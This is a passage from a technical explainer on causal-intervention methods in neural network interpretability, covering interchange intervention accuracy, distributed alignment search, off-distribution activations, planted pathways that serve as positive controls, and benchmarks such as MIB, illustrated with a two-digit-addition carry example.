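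IIA = (number of pairs where the network's answer after the swap equals the algorithm's answer after the swap) / n.

An IIA of 100% means perfect agreement on the pairs tested, but a location that has no effect on the output still scores above zero. When the two runs have the same partial sum, the algorithm predicts no change, and swapping the values at that location causes none. With random digits, the partial sums match 6.7% of the time. A variable that is true or false with equal probability matches half the time, so its baseline is 50%.

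The average also doesn't show which swaps failed. An IIA of 90% could mean that the network follows the algorithm except for scattered noise, or that it does something else on a particular tenth of the problems, which may be the ones that matter for explaining its errors.

### Learning where a variable is

In the adding example, the researcher guessed the location. She could also try many groups of neurons, but a network may spread one variable over neurons that hold other variables too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It has two hidden units:

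h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. On the inputs (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. A researcher tries to replace the first input with its value from (1, 1) by copying h₁ from that run. Under the algorithm, the output should be "true", since both inputs are now 1. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The swap fails because h₁ and h₂ are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so neither unit encodes the first input by itself. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates again, the network outputs "true".

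Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. Let h be an activation with d entries and R a d × d matrix that rotates it without changing lengths or angles. The researcher assigns the first k entries of Rh to the variable. Let P be the matrix that keeps those k entries and sets the others to zero. Swapping them between the base and source runs gives

Rh_new = Rh_base + P(Rh_source − Rh_base).

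The inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, so multiplying by Rᵀ returns the result to the original activation space:

h_new = h_base + RᵀPR(h_source − h_base).

When k is 1, this is a swap along a single direction, like the swaps of birth years in Llama-2-7B.

To find R, DAS minimises

−Σ log p(y | base run after the swap),

where y is the answer the algorithm predicts for each pair. Gradient descent changes only R, and the network's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the layer and k. This procedure searches for the rotation under which the hypothesis looks most accurate, so a high IIA on the pairs used for training is weaker evidence than the same score on new ones.

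### Perfect scores with different meanings

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that solves a comparison task perfectly. The network receives four objects and has to decide whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). For example, it should answer "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does. The researchers compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task:

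| Intermediate variables | IIA at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These are the best scores from three runs, measured on the training pairs, for layers of 16 neurons with eight dimensions per variable. When the researchers matched the variables to groups of neurons instead of using a learned rotation, the first algorithm scored at most 0.73 at layer 1.

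The low scores in the last row are evidence against the third algorithm, although it gives the same answers as the other two. The first two algorithms are compatible, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the first one. The alignment that scored 1.00 for both equalities should therefore have given a near-perfect score for w = x alone, but the separate search reached only 0.90. So a somewhat low IIA can mean that DAS failed to find an alignment that exists.

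The researchers then looked for a part of the "w = x" subspace that held the identity of w. They found none (the IIA was 0.51), so the network seems to have already compared w with x by that point.

A second experiment used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But this time the subspace divided almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was storing the identities of both words, and the perfect score did not mean that it had already computed how they were related.

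### When any algorithm fits

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Any reversible map φ will do: apply φ to both activations, swap some entries, and apply its inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, the test tells a researcher almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

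- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose it adds all three numbers at once and never computes a + b. Each input produces a different activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from the activation and calculate a + b. The map puts 3 in one entry and records the rest of the activation in the others. The researcher replaces the 3 with 9 and applies the inverse map. No ordinary input produces this combination of entries, so the inverse map can send it anywhere, including to an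 activation for which the network answers 12. The swap therefore succeeds even though only the map computes a + b.

The theorem's claim about "any network" depends on the last assumption, so it does not cover networks that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues studied those networks in experiments, using reversible neural networks as maps. They trained the maps in the same way as DAS and tested them on new examples.

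One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the final name. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the IIA was essentially perfect at every size even when the weights were still random, before the models had learned any English or any algorithm for choosing names.

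On the task of comparing four objects, the most complex maps scored over 80% on random networks, where guessing gives 50%. On the trained network, DAS had found a difference between layers, but non-linear maps removed it, scoring near-perfectly at all three layers for the two equality algorithms. Similarly, on a logical task with two possible algorithms, rotations fitted one better in the later layers, while non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly.

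The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 examples, IIA on those examples exceeded 99%, so the full set was probably too large for the map to memorise.

### Limiting the map

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. On the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, whereas the IIA of the most complex map was near-perfect from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues say they share but can't justify formally. However, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have supplied part of the solution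 too.

Whether it is safe to use only linear maps depends on how networks store information. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks store sequences in clearly non-linear ways. This is modest support for the restriction, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. If a model stores a partial sum non-linearly, a linear map may miss it, and the researcher will then reject the correct algorithm.

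Another option is to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the map, as Voita and Titov did for probes. In the same Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which suggests that training made the variable easier to find. However, researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. They can at least report scores for a range of maps rather than for just one.

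A third reply is that a genuine alignment should work on inputs the map has never seen, since the theorem's perfect map is an extreme case of overfitting. But Sutter and colleagues observe that their learned maps generalised to unseen data, even on random networks. Their test sentences were new, although the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment on the random network. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps fairly well.

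Generalisation has the best evidence of the three replies, provided the test inputs differ from the training inputs in the right way. But the name experiment covers one model and one task, and the trained model passed with both linear and non-linear maps. A good score on new names therefore suggests that the alignment depends on something the model learned, but doesn't prove that the model runs the proposed algorithm.

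### A carry that the model does not need

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used two-digit addition to show that even a linear map can find an algorithm that a model probably doesn't use. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum exceeds 9 and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. In 27 + 64 = 91 the carry is 1, and in 18 + 11 = 29 it is 0. Swapping the second carry into the first problem should change 91 to 81.

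Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of such problems correctly, but rotations could not align its activations with the carry. The researchers then let the map also stretch and skew two of the coordinates after the rotation. Swaps with this map had the predicted effect much more often on problems not used for training.

Two checks suggest that the model was not using this "carry". First, removing both dimensions from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that later layers may have compensated for the loss. Second, and this is stronger evidence, the same kind of map could make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, and nobody believes the model contains a separate carry for each amount. The researchers conclude that the map had connected two unrelated directions,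 one that separates problems with and without a carry and one that shifts the answer.

They also prove that this can happen with any invertible linear map under certain conditions, and with rotations under stricter ones. Limiting the map therefore reduces the risk of a false match but doesn't eliminate it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself locate each variable in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and algorithm can be aligned in several ways. Anyone who hopes to repair an error at a particular place therefore needs to know whether other alignments place the variable somewhere else.

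### An algorithm that makes the same mistakes

These experiments mostly test algorithms that get every answer right, and *Parasite Features* trained the maps only on problems the models had solved. To explain a model's errors, researchers need a faulty algorithm that produces the same wrong answers.

A low IIA for the correct algorithm is not enough to explain a reasoning failure. Geiger and colleagues (2021) compared two networks on a difficult test of the logical relations between pairs of sentences. BERT got 88.5% right and partly matched the correct algorithm, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3% right and did not match it at all. This fits the idea that BERT did better because it had learned something like that algorithm. But the LSTM's results show only that it was not using the algorithm, not why it gave any particular wrong answer.

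Suppose a model answers 81 to 27 + 64. It may have failed to set the carry, set it but not added it, or misread the 2 as a 1. All three faults produce 81, but they predict different results when the researcher swaps in a carry from another problem:

| Fault | Original answer | After inserting a carry of 1 | After inserting a carry of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carry is never set | 81 | 91 | 81 |
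| The carry is set but not added | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The 2 is misread as 1 | 81 | 81 | 71 |

If neither swap changes the answer, the model may not be using the carry, or the researcher may have swapped values at the wrong location, so she needs to show that swaps at the same location do change the answer on problems the model solves.

The faulty algorithm must also make mistakes as often as the model does. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, so an algorithm that always dropped the carry would get about 45% of random two-digit sums wrong, each by exactly 10. If the model fails on only 5%, the explanation must include a condition for dropping the carry that picks out the problems where the model fails.

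The problem with flexible maps remains even when the proposed algorithm reproduces the model's wrong answers. The theorem would still hold if the task were defined as giving whatever answers the model gives, including its mistakes. With an unrestricted map, every faulty algorithm that reproduces those answers would fit equally well. Fitting the map on the failed problems with the right answers as targets is also risky, because the fitted map may steer the model to those answers. The researcher should fit the map on solved problems and keep it fixed when she tests the failures.

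### Testing the missing carry

Before looking at any results, the researcher would choose the layer, the kind of map and the number of dimensions for the carry. She would write down the three faulty algorithms and select swaps for which they predict different answers, including some that should leave the answer unchanged. She would also include an absurd algorithm in which the carry adds 30 instead of 10.

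She would then fit the map on some combinations of digits and test it on others. If 7 + 4 appears in the ones column during fitting, for example, the test could use 8 + 6. Otherwise the map could memorise which pairs of digits produce a carry, much as the maps for random Pythia models seem to have depended on familiar names.

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting, on copies of the model with random weights. Those copies can't add, so their scores show how high an IIA the map can produce by itself. The trained model's IIA on the new combinations of digits should be well above theirs, and the absurd algorithm should score no higher than an idle location.

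If the first fault is the right explanation, inserting a carry of 1 should change 81 to 91 and correct other failures of this kind. If the absurd algorithm or the random networks score as well as the proposed algorithm, the swaps don't support the missing-carry explanation, even if every swap gives the predicted answer.

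## When an intervention creates the effect it reports

A swap combines parts of two runs, and the result may be an off-distribution activation, one that no ordinary prompt produces. Later layers may process this activation through connections that play no part in the model's normal addition. If a researcher inserts a carry this way and the model's answer changes from 81 to 91, she will probably conclude that the model uses a carry at that location, even though the swap may have created a mechanism that the model doesn't otherwise use.

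### A swap that turns on an unused pathway

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 2 when a sum has a carry and −2 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but a later layer would add 10 to the answer if it became positive. The model handles real carries elsewhere.

Swapping the first entry does nothing because nothing reads it, and swapping the second replaces 0 with 0. Swapping the whole activation, (−2, 0) for (2, 0), also has no effect. But suppose the researcher swaps along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, using the formula from distributed alignment search (DAS):

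(−2, 0) + [(2 − (−2))/√2] × v = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2).

The second entry is now 2, so the model adds 10. The swap turned a difference in an entry that the model never uses into a change in an entry that is normally constant.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. DAS can find a mixture of the two because its training rewards only the predicted answer.

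They found an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Each prompt, like the sentence about Juana and Kristi, named two people and then repeated one name, and the model had to continue with the other. According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name is, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little, but DAS still found a direction there that affected the answer.

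To measure the effect, Makelov and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's and calculated what percentage of this margin the swap removed. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average, which was the aim of the swap.

| What they swapped | Margin removed, MLP | Answers changed, MLP | Margin removed, residual stream | Answers changed, residual stream |
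|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation have no effect on the MLP's output. Most of the swap's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions. Swapping the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, by contrast, all three swaps worked. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned.

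### Illusion or discovery?

Makelov and colleagues call results like the one in the MLP interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

One of Wu and colleagues' objections is that the test for illusions also rejects correct explanations. They use a small network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, which turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. Suppose the input is 1 and the swapped-in values come from a second run with an input of 5. Swapping the third unit, which normally carries the signal, changes the output to 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third unit's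 direction, the swap gave an output of only 1.8, so the test classifies even this obviously correct direction as an illusion.

However, the 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it. Rescaling restores the output to 5, so the third unit passes the test, although Wu and colleagues claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. The diagonal direction also passes, because this network has a single output and only one direction affects it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix has 768 outputs.

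Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the results on names. The swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the margin can fall by half when a name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and that three effects of this size would change the answer. That is a good reason to study small effects, but a researcher who relied on interchange intervention accuracy would still have rejected this direction.

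Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger version of GPT-2 that changed the facts it recalled, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. These swaps often worked, and the effect again disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. But they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues observe that such a direction may only make the model output "Rome" and would probably not work for other facts.

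The two groups also disagree about what a correct explanation would be. The MLP might contain two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out, in which case a swap along one of them would reveal part of how the model works. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely that such cancellation happens in every MLP where these directions exist. Even if such signals exist, they can't explain a wrong answer on an ordinary input unless they stop cancelling, and the swap doesn't test that. The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

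### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study how common off-distribution activations are and give a simple geometric reason to expect them. Suppose a model's activations for some category fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

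They then measured the departures for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and DAS. With all three, the altered activations differed more from ordinary ones than ordinary ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that such departures are often harmless, so they don't make the methods invalid. For example, moving an activation in a direction that the next matrix maps to zero doesn't change that matrix's output.

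One of their small networks shows the harmful kind. It has a hidden unit that computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit outputs zero on all four ordinary activations, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the unit output 0.5. This output alone changes the network's decision to class A, although the unit plays no part in recognising ordinary class A inputs. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also changes the decision, but through a unit that does respond to ordinary class A inputs. The same intervention can therefore work through the network's normal mechanism on one input but not on another.

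Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. Which unit was responsible matters if she wants to explain how the network normally decides, but not if she claims only that she can control the decision. Some harm may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the altered activation produces class A in most contexts, but in some it produces class C, even though neither the context nor the activation would normally lead to C.

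Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the departures by adding a penalty to DAS. The penalty keeps each altered activation close to the average of ordinary activations with the same variable values. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. But a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to identify which departures were harmful.

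### Planting pathways to test the detectors

A detector for harmful swaps is hard to test because nobody knows which swaps in a real model worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building hidden pathways into four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

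They planted pathways for two grammatical tasks. In one, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

A planted unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs to a later MLP and outputs the amount by which it exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the highest value on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.1, for example, the unit outputs zero on every prompt, but outputs 0.9 if a swap pushes the sum to 5. The model's answers to the benchmark prompts therefore stay the same. The pathways came in four kinds:

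- New units that influence the answer directly.
- Units that push one of the model's existing neurons beyond its normal range.
- Units that spread the push over 64 existing neurons.
- Units that spread it over 128 existing neurons while keeping each within its normal range, so that only the combination is unusual.

After each intervention, Liu and Chen turned off the planted pathways and checked the answer again. If the intervention had succeeded but the answer reversed with the pathways off, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

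### Distance from normal is a poor warning

On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an altered activation is from ordinary ones did worse than chance at detecting these cases among successful interventions (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). On average, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism produced activations closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. The same measures did better when the comparison included failed interventions, but researchers mostly draw conclusions from the successful ones.

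Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens downstream. For every neuron in the later MLPs, they record its range at the final token on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping each neuron to its range, so that a value above the range becomes the maximum and a value below it becomes the minimum. Their score is

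(margin after the swap − margin after the swap with clamping) / typical margin on ordinary prompts,

where the margin is in favour of the answer the swap produced, and negative scores count as zero. Suppose the typical margin is 4, and a swap makes the model prefer "she" by 3. If clamping reduces that preference to 0.5, the score is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

For the first three kinds of pathway, clamping had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 across both tasks and all four models. It did much worse on the fourth kind, where no neuron leaves its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried a variant that first moves the later activations towards combinations seen on similar ordinary prompts. On the pronoun task, the scores were:

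| Model | Distance to nearest ordinary activation, all pathways | Clamping, first three kinds | Clamping, fourth kind | Variant, fourth kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The high scores partly result from how Liu and Chen identified wrong-mechanism successes. They used nearly the same operation as clamping, which turns new units off because those units are always inactive on ordinary prompts. They therefore treat the first three kinds as a sanity check and the fourth as the informative test. Individual results are also unstable. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and clamping's AUROC fell from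 0.86 to 0.76.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained the pathways. On the pronoun task, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes with the first three kinds of pathway. For the fourth kind, the share was between 6% and 25%. On the agreement task, it ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% for one kind of pathway in Qwen2.5-7B.

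They then barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. This should have removed most of the genuine signal, but on the pronoun task DAS still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with the first three kinds of pathway. Between 76% and 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of ordinary DAS's successes on the pronoun task that were pathway-dominated from nearly 100% to under 5%, while its success rate fell by only 6 to 11 percentage points. Combining the penalty with the barred directions made DAS succeed less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. The penalty therefore seems to help only when DAS has a genuine mechanism to find.

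These results show that DAS will use a convenient hidden pathway. But Liu and Chen chose how strong the pathways were and often made them push towards the predicted answer, so the 81% to 100% range doesn't measure how many such pathways ordinary training creates.

### What happened in unmodified models

Liu and Chen looked for natural cases by applying the clamping test to the original models, and they added a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than one typical margin. With standard methods, including full activation swaps and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models were suspicious, and none in Qwen2.5-7B were.

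In Pythia-6.9B, distributed alignment search (DAS) often succeeded even when it could use neither its original direction nor the single direction of greatest variation. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal may extend beyond the two excluded directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task (about 32%) were suspicious under the same restriction, as were 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of them came from interventions at the final token and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway that could be turned off to confirm the diagnosis.

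The low rates elsewhere are informative only if the test can detect wrong mechanisms, so Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% for the fourth. The unmodified models therefore rarely depended on single neurons leaving their range, but they might often have depended on unusual combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at an earlier position.

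In all of these tasks, the answer is a single word determined by grammar or a repeated name. Liu and Chen tested no arithmetic or multi-step reasoning, so we don't know whether their detection rates or the low rates in unmodified models carry over to those tasks. Clamping would also be harder to apply to them, because a neuron's normal range when the model writes "91" may depend on whether the model is adding 27 and 64 or copying a total from earlier in its text.

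### When later layers hide an effect

Unused pathways can also make an important component look irrelevant. In self-repair, later layers compensate for a component that a researcher has removed. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that normally dormant parts of a language model can become active after an ablation. GPT-2 also has backup heads that do a similar job to the main heads that copy the right name.

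Suppose the right answer has a margin of 4, and one head supplies 3 of it. If a researcher removes this head and a backup supplies 2.5, the margin falls only to 3.5, and she might wrongly conclude that the head hardly matters. To find the head's direct contribution, she can hold the later components at their values from the intact run while she removes it, which lowers the margin to 1. But this also blocks any influence the head normally has through those components, so she should report both results.

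Self-repair also makes it harder to interpret interventions that correct reasoning errors. If removing a head corrects a wrong name, a backup may have supplied the right one, so the correction doesn't prove that the model's usual mechanism was already working.

The clamping test has the same weakness, because later layers may react to the clamped neurons. Liu and Chen warn that the test can then overstate how much a decision depended on unusual activity. This is another reason to treat the Qwen cases as candidates.

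### Checking an inserted carry

Suppose a model wrongly says that 27 + 64 is 81, and a researcher changes the answer to 91 by swapping in a carry along a learned direction. She should record the model's activity on additions it solves, then repeat the swap while keeping later activity within the recorded range and close to the recorded combinations. If the answer returns to 81, the repair probably depended on activity that normal addition doesn't involve.

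If the answer stays at 91, she needs a positive control to learn whether her check would have detected a repair created by the swap. In a copy of the model, she could plant some pathways that add 10 only when a swap pushes activations outside their normal range, and others that respond only to unusual combinations of activations. She should then report what percentage of repairs through each kind of pathway her check detects. If it detects 90% of the first kind and 2% of the second, finding nothing makes only the first kind unlikely.

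She should also repeat the repair with a complete activation from an ordinary run, such as 18 + 13 = 31, which has a carry and the same final digit as 27 + 64. If the location holds only the carry, the answer should still change to 91, whereas an answer of 31 would suggest that she has copied the other problem's total. The new activation is normal for that location but may be unusual in combination with the rest of the run, so she still needs the downstream check. If the learned direction produces 91 but complete activations with a carry leave the answer at 81, the swap along that direction has probably created the effect, as it seems to have done in GPT-2's MLP.

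## Checking the methods against known mechanisms and chance

Researchers can't look up how an ordinary language model adds 27 and 64 to check whether a method has found the right mechanism. But they can first test the method on a network whose mechanism they already know. They should also test it where there is no mechanism to find, to learn how often it finds one anyway.

### Networks with an answer key

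Compiling a network instead of training it gives researchers the most complete account of its mechanism to check their methods against. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights, so researchers know what every part of the network computes. These networks are less realistic than trained ones, and Tracr's developers expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model.

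The 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* (2024) learned their weights through training, but the training also determined which components form the circuit. It made swaps at chosen components have the effects that a given algorithm predicts, and kept the other components from influencing the answer. On these networks, a search method called ACDC, which tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output, found the true circuits much more reliably than an older method.

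*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of something, such as a city's country. The researcher knows the facts in advance but not the mechanism. If the country stored for Paris is replaced with the one stored for Tokyo, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that it is in Europe. In Llama-2-7B, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) trained on several attributes at once gave the best results.

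### Scoring circuits of every size

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that compares methods on the same tasks and models. One track tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find a single intermediate variable. Both use four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and answering school science questions. The second track also includes RAVEL's questions about cities. The benchmark uses four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and a fifth that Mueller and colleagues trained to complete names using a known circuit.

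To score a circuit C, they replace everything outside it with activations from a second prompt that has a different answer. They then measure the margin m by which the model still prefers the original answer. If N is the intact model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Suppose the intact model scores the original answer 4 points above the other answer, and replacing everything puts it 4 points below. A circuit that keeps the original answer 2 points ahead has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that reduce the right answer's lead.

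Larger circuits usually score higher, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k, their two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so zero is the best score. If f rises from 0.75 at 10% of the connections to 0.95 at 20%, this range adds 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 to the CPR and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the CMD. The CMD is more useful for explaining a failure, because it also counts components that push the model towards wrong answers. But half the range of k covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections, which hardly simplify anything. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections, which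 a person might be able to study, barely affect either score.

Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. The best method on average was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each swap without making the swap. Its CMD was 0.03 for names in GPT-2 and 0.22 for the harder science questions in Llama.

The methods ranked differently on the model with the known circuit, where Mueller and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each method separated true connections from the rest. The method with the best average scored 0.71. A simpler version, which replaces activations with their mean, scored 0.78, although its CMD in GPT-2 was much worse, at 0.29. Patching each connection individually had the best CMD in GPT-2, at 0.02, but its AUROC on the known circuit was only 0.28, which is worse than chance. These are different networks, and Mueller and colleagues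 used fewer examples for individual patching because it is slow, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is the true one.

### Finding a single variable

In the second track, the proposed algorithm for multiple-choice questions first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. Suppose one prompt has options A to D and the last is right, while a second prompt has options W to Z and the second is right. Swapping the position from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer B, while swapping in the letter should make it answer X.

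Mueller and colleagues scored the methods by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. These are the averages over layers for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Variable | DAS | Individual neurons | Sparse features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right option | 94% | 86% | 80% | 77% |
| Position of the right option | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
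| A city's country | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

"Neurons" here are the individual entries of an activation. For both neurons and sparse features, the researchers trained a mask to choose which ones to swap. Sparse features did no better than neurons overall, so training an autoencoder brought no benefit for finding these variables. The researchers tested two public collections of autoencoders, and others might do better.

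DAS did best on the benchmark, but it learns its directions by maximising the same score the benchmark reports. Some of its successes may also come from pathways like those Liu and Chen planted.

The results were worst for the carry, the variable most relevant to reasoning. In Gemma-2-2B, all methods performed at chance. The methods may have missed the carry, or these models may add without one, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two. Mueller and colleagues also removed every example that the model got wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how well any method explains failures.

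### A better score with two explanations

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which other researchers entered their methods. In the circuit track, entrants improved some scores by averaging several methods or by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, but no method was best on both measures.

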